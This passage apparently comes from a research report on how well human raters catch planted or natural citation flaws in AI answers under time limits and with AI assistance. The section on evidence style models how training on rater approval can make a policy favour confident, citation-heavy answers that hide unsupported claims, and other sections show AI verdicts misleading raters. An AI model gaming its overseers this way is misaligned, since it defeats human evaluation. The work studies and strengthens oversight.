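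No study has measured whether unaided people catch fabricated citations more often than non-supporting ones. Li and Aral come closest, because they analyzed broken and irrelevant links separately. Broken links lowered trust by 0.021 points (standard error 0.017) and irrelevant ones by 0.009 (standard error 0.066). The second estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be larger than the benefit of having references at all. A broken link also differs from a fabricated citation, because real pages disappear too.

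Raters can expose an invented paper more quickly than a real one that doesn't support the claim, but they have no reason to search for a title unless they suspect it. A quotation next to the claim, however, can immediately reveal a lack of support. GopherCite's raters rejected almost all the random sentences they saw as evidence, without opening anything. How often raters catch a flaw may therefore depend as much on how the rating page displays the evidence as on the flaw itself.

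A planted-citation test could answer the question for a particular rating page with a modest number of items. If raters catch 60% of one kind and 40% of the other, about 95 planted items of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the judgments are independent.

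## How detection changes with the time raters have

A rater might have ten minutes to judge an answer but submit a verdict after four, having spent only one minute reading the cited pages. If the flaw isn't visible in the answer, the rater can catch it only during that minute. The developer controls the time allowed by setting a deadline or a rate of pay, but the rater decides how much of that time to use and how much to spend reading the sources.

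People often leave time unused. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 paid workers 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers about a text of roughly 5,000 words. Workers took a median of 69 seconds when they had only the text and under a minute when the page also showed short extracts chosen as evidence. They were more accurate with the extracts.

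In pilot rounds, changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference to accuracy. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still be too short for a text of that length. They also changed the limit from round to round, so practice could have hidden a small effect.

A limited literature search found no experiment that gave raters different amounts of time to catch planted citations. The closest evidence is a study of how long citations take to check and experiments that restricted people's time to judge news, images and long texts.

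### How long a cited sentence takes to check

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured how the wording of an answer affects the time people need to verify it. GPT-4 answered questions by stringing together exact quotations from sources, then rewrote each answer in three ways. The paraphrased version kept all the information but changed the words. The "entailed" version condensed the quotations or drew conclusions from them, without adding anything that didn't follow. The "abstractive" version could also add claims that weren't based on the quotations.

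The team also tested two systems that could add citations after writing the answer. One combined GPT-4 with Google's Vertex software, and the other was Google Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024. Including a plain list of source extracts, the team tested seven systems on 480 questions, which included ordinary web searches, medical queries and questions that required combining several sources. These models are out of date, but the reading times depend more on people than on models.

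Thirty-one Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a screening test judged the answers one sentence at a time, deciding whether the cited sources together supported everything in the sentence. The source text appeared beside the sentence with the cited passages highlighted. A timer ran from when the worker moved on to a sentence until they submitted a verdict. No worker checked citations in two versions of the answer to the same question, since familiarity would have sped up the second check. The team divided each time by that worker's average for quoted sentences so that slow readers wouldn't distort the comparison.

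Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took about three times as long. Part of the reason is that sentences in the freer styles usually carried more citations:

| Type of answer | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|
| Quoted | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 3.14 |
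| Gemini | 1.00 |

Dividing the times by these averages gives a rough time per citation. By that measure, paraphrased sentences took about 25% longer than quoted ones, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took only about 14% longer. But the number of citations can't fully explain the times, because Gemini's sentences had one citation each and still took longer than any of the four versions GPT-4 wrote from sources.

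Workers took longer to check sentences whose citations didn't fully support them, and the freer styles had more of these sentences. However, Worledge and colleagues found that checking time also rose as the styles became freer among fully supported sentences. The entailed and abstractive answers had far fewer words than the quoted ones but took as long or longer to check in full.

Quotations might help raters less in a planted-citation test than they did here. The instructions told these workers to trust that every quotation was exact, so they only had to check that it wasn't out of context. Raters who also had to watch for invented quotations would lose some of the time saved. These workers also never had to open a link or find the passage. If that adds 30 seconds to every check, the gap between a 60-second check and an 84-second one shrinks from 40% to 27%.

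The study measured how long people took to reach a verdict, but not how often they caught a known flaw.

### A model of checks per minute

A simple model shows how slower checks could lower the detection rate. Suppose an answer has eight citations, one of them flawed, and a rater who checks the flawed one catches it 90% of the time. If the rater has T seconds and each check takes t seconds, the number of citations checked is k = T/t, rounded down and never more than eight. The detection rate is then

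D = 0.9 × k/8

| Time per check | Three minutes allowed | Ten minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3 checked, 34% caught | 8 checked, 90% caught |
| 84 seconds | 2 checked, 23% caught | 7 checked, 79% caught |
| 180 seconds | 1 checked, 11% caught | 3 checked, 34% caught |

The 60-second starting point is invented. The other two times, 84 and 180 seconds, are 40% longer and three times as long, like the increases Worledge and colleagues measured. Their threefold increase was for sentences with about three citations each, so 180 seconds is probably too long for a single citation.

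The model assumes that raters spend all their time on checks, choose citations at random, and check just as well when they hurry. None of these is likely to be quite true:

- **Raters also have to read the answer.** If that takes a minute, a rater with three minutes and 60-second checks covers two citations instead of three, and detection falls from 34% to 23%. A rater with ten minutes can still check all eight.
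- **Raters may start with the citations that look suspicious.** Suppose a rater goes straight to the flawed citation half the time and otherwise picks at random. One check then gives 51% detection instead of 11%. But if the flawed citation looks the most respectable of the eight and the rater leaves it until last, even seven checks will miss it.
- **Raters may check faster when time is short.** With 30-second checks, three minutes cover six citations. If hurrying lowers the catch rate per check from 90% to 60%, overall detection rises from 34% to 45%. If the flaw takes careful reading and the catch rate drops to 20%, overall detection falls to 15%.

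Hurrying helps raters most in catching flaws they can see quickly, such as a cited page on the wrong topic. It is likely to make them worse at catching citations that only partly support a claim.

Under the model, raters would also catch more flaws if they divided the citations between them. With 60-second checks, two raters with four minutes each would catch 90% of the flaws if one checked the first four citations and the other checked the last four. If each instead picked four at random, they would check some citations twice and catch about 70%.

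### Experiments with time limits

#### News and images

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 Americans each judge whether 32 news headlines were true. Half the headlines were false. People with no time limit were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for those with six seconds per headline. Estimated skill (roughly d-prime) was 1.44 without the limit and 1.17 with it. People's readiness to call a headline false didn't clearly change. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study without one had taken a median of 6.9 seconds.

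Shorter time therefore seems to reduce people's skill, whereas rare flaws mainly make them stricter.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) came closer to a planted-item test in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. Their software took headlines from major news outlets as they appeared and had GPT-4 insert false information into some of them. For two weeks, 110 people received three headlines a day on their phones and rated how likely each was to be accurate, from 1 to 5. For a random selection of headlines, they had seven seconds to read the text but unlimited time to rate it.

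The reading limit raised the ratings of false headlines by 0.22 points and made no significant difference to true ones. Without the limit, the gap between ratings of true and false headlines was 1.09 points, and the limit reduced it by about a quarter. Unlimited time to think afterwards evidently didn't make up for the lost reading time. This is a reason to consider how long raters spend reading the source as well as their total time.

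Extra time seems to help most in the first few seconds. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people looked at pictures for a randomly chosen time and judged whether AI had made them. Accuracy on AI-generated pictures was 72% after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Each extra second added about 1.25 percentage points between one and five seconds, but 0.2 between ten and twenty. Accuracy on real pictures stopped improving after about five seconds.

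People in these experiments needed only seconds and didn't have to open a second document. The results make it plausible that short deadlines reduce detection, but they can't show how large the reduction would be for a rater with several links to read.

#### Timed and untimed reading

A larger difference appeared when people had to find an answer in a long text. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built a set of four-choice questions about articles of up to 6,000 words. To find out which questions were hard, they had five workers answer each one with 45 seconds of access to the article, enough to skim it or search for a word. These workers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Workers with no time limit agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time.

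Time probably explains much of this gap, but the comparison wasn't randomized and the tasks differed in other ways. A timed worker got ten questions about ten different articles, while an untimed worker read one article and answered twenty questions about it. The untimed workers' votes also helped decide which answer counted as correct, and this raises their score. In a separate check, three new readers answered each of 367 questions, and their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time.

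Accuracy under the 45-second limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers got better at searching. Practice can therefore raise scores a great deal without extra time, which is useful to know when planning a planted-citation test.

Second, Pang and colleagues added some easy questions, such as who spoke a certain line, to catch workers who weren't trying. Workers answered 83.8% of these correctly in the same 45 seconds. A rater can expose an invented quotation with the same kind of text search, so a short deadline should reduce detection less for invented quotations than for sources that support only part of a claim.

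#### A case where limits helped

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that time limits improved workers' judgments of whether a document was relevant to a topic. Their judgments matched editors' most closely when they had 25 to 30 seconds per document. The limit may have kept them focused on a simple decision. Judging relevance is much like checking that a cited page is on the right topic, and most of the flawed citations in Onweller and colleagues' audit would pass that check. A time limit that works well for judging relevance could easily be too short for checking whether a page supports a claim.

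### When extra time doesn't help

More time does little to help a rater who can't recognize the flaw. A person who doesn't know that a trial lacked a control group, or why that matters, can read the paper twice and still approve the citation. In the experiment with AI-generated pictures, people did worse than chance on 17% of the fake pictures whether they had twenty seconds or unlimited time. The contractors who looked for planted bugs in ChatGPT's code spent about fifty minutes on each example and still missed some bugs because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

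Pay can also give raters a reason not to use extra time. Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each correct answer, intending the bonus to discourage guessing. A worker who takes one minute per question and is right 65% of the time earns $24.60 an hour. A worker who takes 90 seconds and gets every answer right earns $22. Most workers finished early, which is unsurprising at these rates. Raters paid a flat fee per answer have even less reason to use the extra time.

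Higher stakes can make people slow down without necessarily improving their decisions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision, but this had little effect on how well they used the AI's advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people with more at stake also took longer and tended to accept wrong AI advice more often. Both experiments gave people AI advice, so the results may differ for raters working alone.

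### Why comparing slow and fast raters misleads

Comparing slow and fast judgments in old rating logs may not be an adequate substitute for an experiment. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for people judging possible disinformation. Their judgments of whether an item was true were correct 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, and 67.3% of the time when they were faster. The paper calls the difference exploratory because each person made several judgments and the analysis didn't account for that.

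Even a better analysis of rating times might not show how extra time affects detection, because raters choose how long to take. Hard items take longer and lead to more mistakes. Suppose raters spend two minutes on easy flaws and catch 80% of them, but spend six minutes on hard flaws and catch 40%. More time would appear to halve the detection rate, even if an extra minute would have helped every rater. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that when people matched names in a text to database entries, slower workers did better on some names and worse on others.

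Raters also get faster with experience, so a quick judgment may come from a practiced rater or from one who has stopped reading. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) reports that people who checked whether sources supported a model's text got faster with practice, and that their work also improved on one of the three tasks. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), fact-checking workers sped up over the first four statements and then kept a steady pace.

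Catching a flaw can also be what makes a judgment slow, since the rater has to confirm the problem and write it down.

### Randomizing the time limit

To avoid these problems, the evaluator can assign time limits at random. For example, each rater could work some shifts with three minutes per answer, some with six and some with ten, in random order. Changing the limit by shift gives raters time to settle into a pace. Each limit should appear equally often early and late in the test, so that practice doesn't favor one of them.

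Every planted flaw and clean control should appear under all three time limits, with different raters for each. The controls are needed because hurried raters might start flagging citations they haven't read. The evaluator should also vary where the flawed citation appears in the answer. Raters who check from the top down will miss the last few citations when time is short, and the evaluator wouldn't see this if all the flaws were near the top.

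Raters should earn the same hourly rate under every time limit, or the test will measure the effect of pay as well as time. If a rater runs out of time on a planted item, the evaluator should count it as a miss. Sultan and colleagues left out the 2% of answers that came too late, which made little difference in their study. With long answers to check, raters would run out of time most often on the hardest items, and leaving those out would make detection under the short limit look better than it is.

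The main comparison should group raters by the time limit they were assigned, regardless of how long they took. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points in detection rates between two limits can take nearly 400 planted items per limit, or more if each rater judges several.

The rating software should also record which sources each rater opened and for how long. For flaws that raters can see only in the source,

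detection rate = share who opened the flawed source × share of those who caught the flaw

Detection could be 27% because 30% of raters opened the source and 90% of those caught the flaw, or because 60% opened it and 45% of those caught it. More time for checking might help in the first case, but the second suggests that raters need training or expertise. The share of openers who catch the flaw is only a rough guide, since raters choose which sources to open and may leave a page open without reading it.

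A developer can use these results to estimate how much rater time each extra catch takes. Suppose 10 answers in 100 have a flaw, and raising the limit from three minutes to ten per answer increases detection from 30% to 60%. If raters use all the time, they work nearly 12 more hours and catch three more flaws, or about four hours per extra catch. If 50 of the 100 answers have a flaw, they catch 15 more in the same added time, or about 47 minutes per extra catch.

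## How AI assistance changes detection

An AI assistant can save raters time by finding the relevant part of a source, or by judging the citation before they do. Its effect on the detection rate depends on how often it is right and on what raters do when it is wrong. In the earlier example, an answer cites a clinic's three-month report as evidence that a drop in missed appointments lasted a year. An assistant could help with this citation in several ways:

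| Form of assistance | What the rater would see |
|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | The paragraphs of the report that share the most words with the claim |
| Selected quotation | "We recorded attendance from January to March" |
| Critique | "The report covers three months, so it can't show that the drop lasted a year" |
| Verdict | "Not supported", perhaps with a confidence of 80% |

When an AI assistant shows a rater passages, the rater still has to judge the citation, but a verdict lets the rater skip that step. A wrong verdict can therefore do more harm than an unhelpful passage. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI output or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. A rater who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone, so to measure the harm, researchers have to compare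 assisted and unassisted raters on the items the AI got wrong.

### Critiques of misleading summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of AI assistance that used planted flaws. Each OpenAI contractor summarized one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, then wrote a second, misleading summary with a severe flaw that was hard to find. The misleading summary might contradict something the text only implied, or leave out an important detail. The contractor also recorded the intended flaw.

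Other contractors, who hadn't seen the text before, listed every problem they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt with one click and then edit. Contractors had no time limit and had instructions to take long enough to find every possible problem at least 90% of the time.

Contractors found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so if the two are independent, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 32 points. The critiques probably helped, but it's unclear by how much.

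The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the reported problems were valid. They accepted 73% of those from unassisted contractors and 71% of those from assisted ones. Assisted contractors reported more valid problems per summary (0.96, up from 0.62) but also more invalid ones (about 0.39, up from 0.23, calculated from the acceptance rates). Saunders and colleagues had no summaries known to be sound, so their results can't fully separate better detection from a greater readiness to criticize.

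In an earlier trial, contractors found 0.74 problems per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Adding quotations that supported the critiques saved contractors nearly a minute but did not help them find more problems. Simple software that highlighted the longest phrases shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

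The language model is long out of date, but the team counted catches in the same way as a planted-citation test.

### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance. The Google DeepMind team used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the team treated the majority judgment as correct.

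The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web and selected quotations. It then explained whether the quotations supported each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

The assistant judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for unassisted raters. But for the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The team focused on these 280 because a developer could let the AI handle the rest.

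For the comparison, separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of the assistant's output. Their accuracy on the 280 sentences was:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

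The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% as the overall accuracy without assistance, but 67.3% fits the paper's other results.

Search results with quotations raised overall accuracy by 6 points, and no other form of assistance improved it significantly. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong, despite several warnings on the page that the AI's output could mislead them. A verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. With a verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not quite significant.

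Search results without selected quotations had no clear effect, whether the AI was right or wrong. In another condition, raters saw arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy. They didn't over-rely on either, but their overall accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, even though they could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgments right.

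#### The effect of practice

The team later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience checking facts. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

Practice is the likely explanation, but the team didn't assign practice at random, and the mix of participants may also have changed. Either way, a developer who measures how much an assistant helps new raters can't assume the benefit will last.

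#### What the results imply for citations

These errors were natural, not planted. Accuracy counts both the inaccurate sentences that raters rejected and the accurate ones they approved, so the 6-point gain could come from a higher detection rate, fewer false alarms or both.

Raters were also judging whether a sentence was true, using any source they could find. For a planted-citation test, the assistant should search only the cited source. Suppose a sentence says that a drop in missed appointments lasted a year, but cites a report that covers only three months. If the assistant finds another paper confirming the claim, the rater may approve the citation even though the cited report doesn't support it.

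### Assistants that argue for an answer

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested assistance by planting wrong answers. People checked details that an AI model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife research, such as the study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an AI explanation arguing that the answer was right.

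People given the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those given the full article, and faster. Those given explanations were also faster but less likely to detect wrong answers. Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify every answer, so the explanations were deliberately one-sided, although the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The results therefore apply more to a policy that justifies its own citations than to an independent critic.

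Irons and colleagues suggest that the full source may still be better for complex answers. This could matter when a source only partly supports a claim. A search based on the clinic claim's wording would probably find the paragraph with the 20% and 14% figures, but it might miss the one that says when the study ended.

Other designs try to make people weigh the evidence themselves. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting online content chose which legal provision applied to it. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times as high with this "evaluative" assistance as with conventional explanations (95% interval 4 to 28). For example, if 20% of people chose correctly with conventional explanations, about 73% would do so with evaluative assistance.

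People in that study did much worse when the AI's suggestion was nearly right than when it was far off. An assistant makes a similar error when it calls a partly supported citation fully supported.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to detecting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant, so seeing two answers had no clear effect, good or bad, on how well people handled the model's mistakes.

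The team also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people about the parts the model was unsure about. This improved accuracy by 25 points on reading comprehension but did not improve deception detection. For citations, asking separately about the size of the drop and how long it lasted could help raters notice when a source supports only part of a claim, though the experiment didn't test this.

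### Editing a model's labels

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied judgments of citations directly in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a long-running evaluation of search systems, and this track covered systems that write answers with citations. Judges read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. The flaws occurred naturally rather than being planted, and no expert had established the correct label for every citation.

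On 22 topics, judges labeled from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o, a now-outdated OpenAI model, 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, judges saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and agreement was 72.1%.

Because the topics differed, some of the increase could have come from easier citations. GPT-4o gave slightly fewer partial-support labels on the second set, and judges disputed these labels most. But this difference accounts for only one or two of the 16 points. Most of the increase occurred within each type of label. For example, judges agreed with 33% of GPT-4o's partial-support labels when working from scratch and 59% when editing.

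#### Accuracy or anchoring

Seeing GPT-4o's label may have made judges more accurate. Judges sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a label that contradicted their first impression could have prompted them to look again. The label may also have anchored them, so that they kept it unless it seemed clearly wrong. They still overruled some labels, and rejected 6.3% of all citations as unsupported after GPT-4o had labeled them fully supported, compared with 5.9% when judging from scratch.

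An independent judge reassessed 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original judges from both conditions. For citations that the original judges had labeled from scratch, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of any gain in accuracy. Suppose that the independent judge was always right, and that seeing GPT-4o's label led raters to adopt it in a random selection of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Of the 16 points of extra agreement, about 8 would be corrections, 5 would be new mistakes, and 3 would replace one wrong label with another. Accuracy would then have risen by about 3 points.

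The real gain could be larger or smaller, since judges probably gave way more on some kinds of disagreement than on others. Measuring it would also require rechecking the labels on which the judges and GPT-4o agreed, because anchoring could have caused some of that agreement. A planted-citation test avoids this problem because the evaluator already knows the correct label.

GPT-4o sometimes ignored information at the end of a sentence and labeled the sentence fully supported, an error that would be particularly harmful in such a test. In the clinic example, the unsupported claim that the drop lasted a year comes at the end, so a rater who trusted GPT-4o's label could easily miss it.

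### What AI reviewers miss

Using several AI systems could reduce the number of flaws the assistant misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others, then ran 11 AI reviewers on them. The 11 included two commercial tools and some models run at more than one setting. Together, the reviewers caught 93 of the errors, while the best one, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

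Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every reviewer, and all seven were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' disclosures about preregistration and their statement that they had reported every measure. If the reviewers had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, so combining different models seems more useful than rerunning one, although errors that are hard for one model are often hard for the others.

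An AI model did the scoring, and a person only spot-checked it. None of the 100 errors was a citation flaw. Checking a citation may be easier than noticing a deletion, because the assistant can work out from the claim what evidence to look for.

More catches also came with more comments to read. GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check whether the comments unrelated to the planted errors were correct. A rater who gets 50 comments on a paper may start accepting or dismissing them without checking them.

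### A test of assisted raters

To find out whether an assistant helps, the evaluator has to see what raters do when it is right and when it is wrong:

1. Run the assistant on every planted item and clean control, and save its output.
2. Sort the flaws into those it catches and those it misses, and the controls into those it passes and those it wrongly flags.
3. Assign raters at random to work with or without the saved output, and have both groups judge the same items.

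In the following invented results, one rater from each group judges each item:

| Items | Number | Flagged by unassisted raters | Flagged by assisted raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the assistant catches | 70 | 35 (50%) | 56 (80%) |
| Flaws the assistant misses | 30 | 12 (40%) | 6 (20%) |
| **All flaws** | **100** | **47 (47%)** | **62 (62%)** |
| Controls the assistant passes | 90 | 7 (8%) | 4 (4%) |
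| Controls the assistant wrongly flags | 10 | 1 (10%) | 6 (60%) |
| **All controls** | **100** | **8 (8%)** | **10 (10%)** |

The assistant raises the detection rate from 47% to 62% and adds only two false alarms. However, raters catch half as many of the flaws it misses as they do when working without it, and the averages don't show this.

It matters because the benefit depends on the mix of flaws. Let s be the share of flaws that the assistant catches. Using the rates in the table,

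detection with assistance = 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)

detection without assistance = 0.5s + 0.4(1 − s)

The two are equal when s is 0.4. If the policy's mistakes changed so that the assistant caught fewer than 40% of them, raters would do better without its help.

The unassisted group is essential because flaws that the assistant misses may also be harder for people to catch. In the DeepMind experiment, even raters without assistance did about 10 points worse on sentences that the AI got wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counts over-reliance only where assisted people followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted people reviewed the same point correctly. It found a few such cases for each legal requirement, but the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them.

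#### Getting enough of the assistant's mistakes

Detecting a drop in raters' catch rate from 40% to 20% takes about 80 flaws that the assistant missed in each group, if the judgments are independent. If the assistant misses 30% of flaws, the evaluator would have to plant about 270 to get that many. To save raters' time, the evaluator could make extra flaws, run the assistant on all of them and plant a larger share of those it misses. The results can then be weighted to match the original mix of caught and missed flaws.

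The evaluator could also write the assistant's mistakes. Some raters would see a flaw with a correct critique, and others would see the same flaw with a false verdict of "supported". This keeps the difficulty of the flaw constant, but a scripted mistake may be more or less convincing than a natural one, so the evaluator should report results for the two kinds of mistake separately. The evaluator should also tell raters afterwards which verdicts were false.

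*EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar test, with errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a planted error (21%) as after seeing a correct AI rating (17%). Detecting an error is evidently different from changing a verdict, so the evaluator should record both.

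One way to measure how AI assistance changes detection is to ask raters for a verdict before and after they see the assistant's output. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Asking for an initial verdict only during the test would therefore make raters look more independent than they normally are.

#### When the assistant decides what raters see

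A developer might accept the assistant's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to people. Jain and colleagues did this, showing raters quotations and taking a majority vote on each uncertain sentence. Accuracy across all their sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

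Xu and colleagues found that combining people's unassisted answers with the model's barely improved accuracy, from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The model was often as confident when wrong as when right, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions.

When raters see only the citations that an AI assistant hasn't confidently approved, the evaluator has to count every planted flawed citation the assistant confidently approves as a miss by the whole system. If the assistant confidently approves 30 of 100 planted citations and raters catch 56 of the 70 they receive, the raters' detection rate is 80% but the system's is 56%.

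## How the evidence style a policy learns changes detection

Suppose a policy can present a claim that its source doesn't support either by paraphrasing the source cautiously or by stating the claim flatly and following it with a row of references. In this invented example, raters catch 62% of the flaws in cautious answers but 30% of those in confident ones. They therefore approve more of the flawed answers in the confident style, and training on their ratings makes that style more common. If the policy starts with three cautious answers for every confident one and ends with the opposite mix, the detection rate falls from 54% to 38%, even though the raters check as carefully as before.

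An answer's evidence style includes the number of citations, the choice between quotation and paraphrase, and the tone. A style can spread through training without any intention to mislead, because answers in that style only have to score higher.

Even a slight preference can be enough. If one style leads the other by a constant amount Δr in the reward model's score, and training finds the best balance between that score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, then

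odds of the leading style after training = odds before × e^(Δr/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Going from one confident answer in four to three in four multiplies the odds by nine. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.22 points would do this, and such a lead means that raters prefer the confident answer only about 55% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this balance, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

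### Which styles win approval

On Search Arena, a public website, people put a question to two anonymous AI models that search the web, then vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. For about 800 conversations, they had an AI model label each citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting its claim. They then fitted the preference formula that reward models use, adding terms for the number of each kind of citation.

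Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. For either type, a one-unit lead on the paper's normalized scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The team found that the irrelevant citations involved sources only loosely related to the claim, and claims that departed subtly from what the source said. These are much like the non-supporting citations an evaluator would plant.

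Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also cover more material, and users may have voted for them for that reason. When Ding and colleagues assigned citations at random, irrelevant ones raised trust only slightly, if at all.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while those that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had one of −0.154. The two sites differed in several ways:

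| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | The public | Researchers, including 102 whom the team trained for an hour |
| Questions | Any subject | Scientific literature |
| Sources | Each system ran its own web search | Both models received the same 30 passages |
| Formatting | Varied between models | Plain text in a common format |
| Coefficient for number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
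| Coefficient for supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Coefficient for irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

The voters are the most obvious explanation for the disagreement. Each of the 102 researchers had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, so many could probably tell from memory that a cited paper was about something else. The task matters too, because someone asking about the state of a research field wants the papers themselves, while someone looking for a restaurant may not care about the links. The methods could also explain part of the disagreement, since SciArena's negative coefficient combines irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, and the two teams used different AI models to label citations. Finding out how much the voters matter would require showing both groups the same answers.

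#### Fewer citations, from more sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources. Six citations to six papers score 2.6 for diversity, and six citations to one paper score 0. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win when its lead in diversity was one standard deviation larger, and 3.5 points less likely to win when its lead in number of citations was one standard deviation larger.

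This seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations in votes from the same site. But Hou and colleagues held diversity, length and the amount of unique content constant. With diversity fixed, extra citations are mostly repeated references to the same sources, which readers may find tiresome. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate repeated references from new ones.

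The same pattern appeared in 169 pairs of answers from another dataset, ResearchQA, where the judges had PhDs or were working toward them. These judges also penalized mismatches between the numbered citations in the text and the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10 points. This doesn't show that the judges checked whether the sources supported the claims, because a rater can see that citation [7] has no entry in the list without opening any of the sources.

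#### AI models as raters

Developers also use AI models as raters. Hou and colleagues tested four of these models by changing the reference list of one answer in each pair of ResearchQA answers and leaving its text alone. This is one of the few experiments with planted citation flaws. The models couldn't open the sources.

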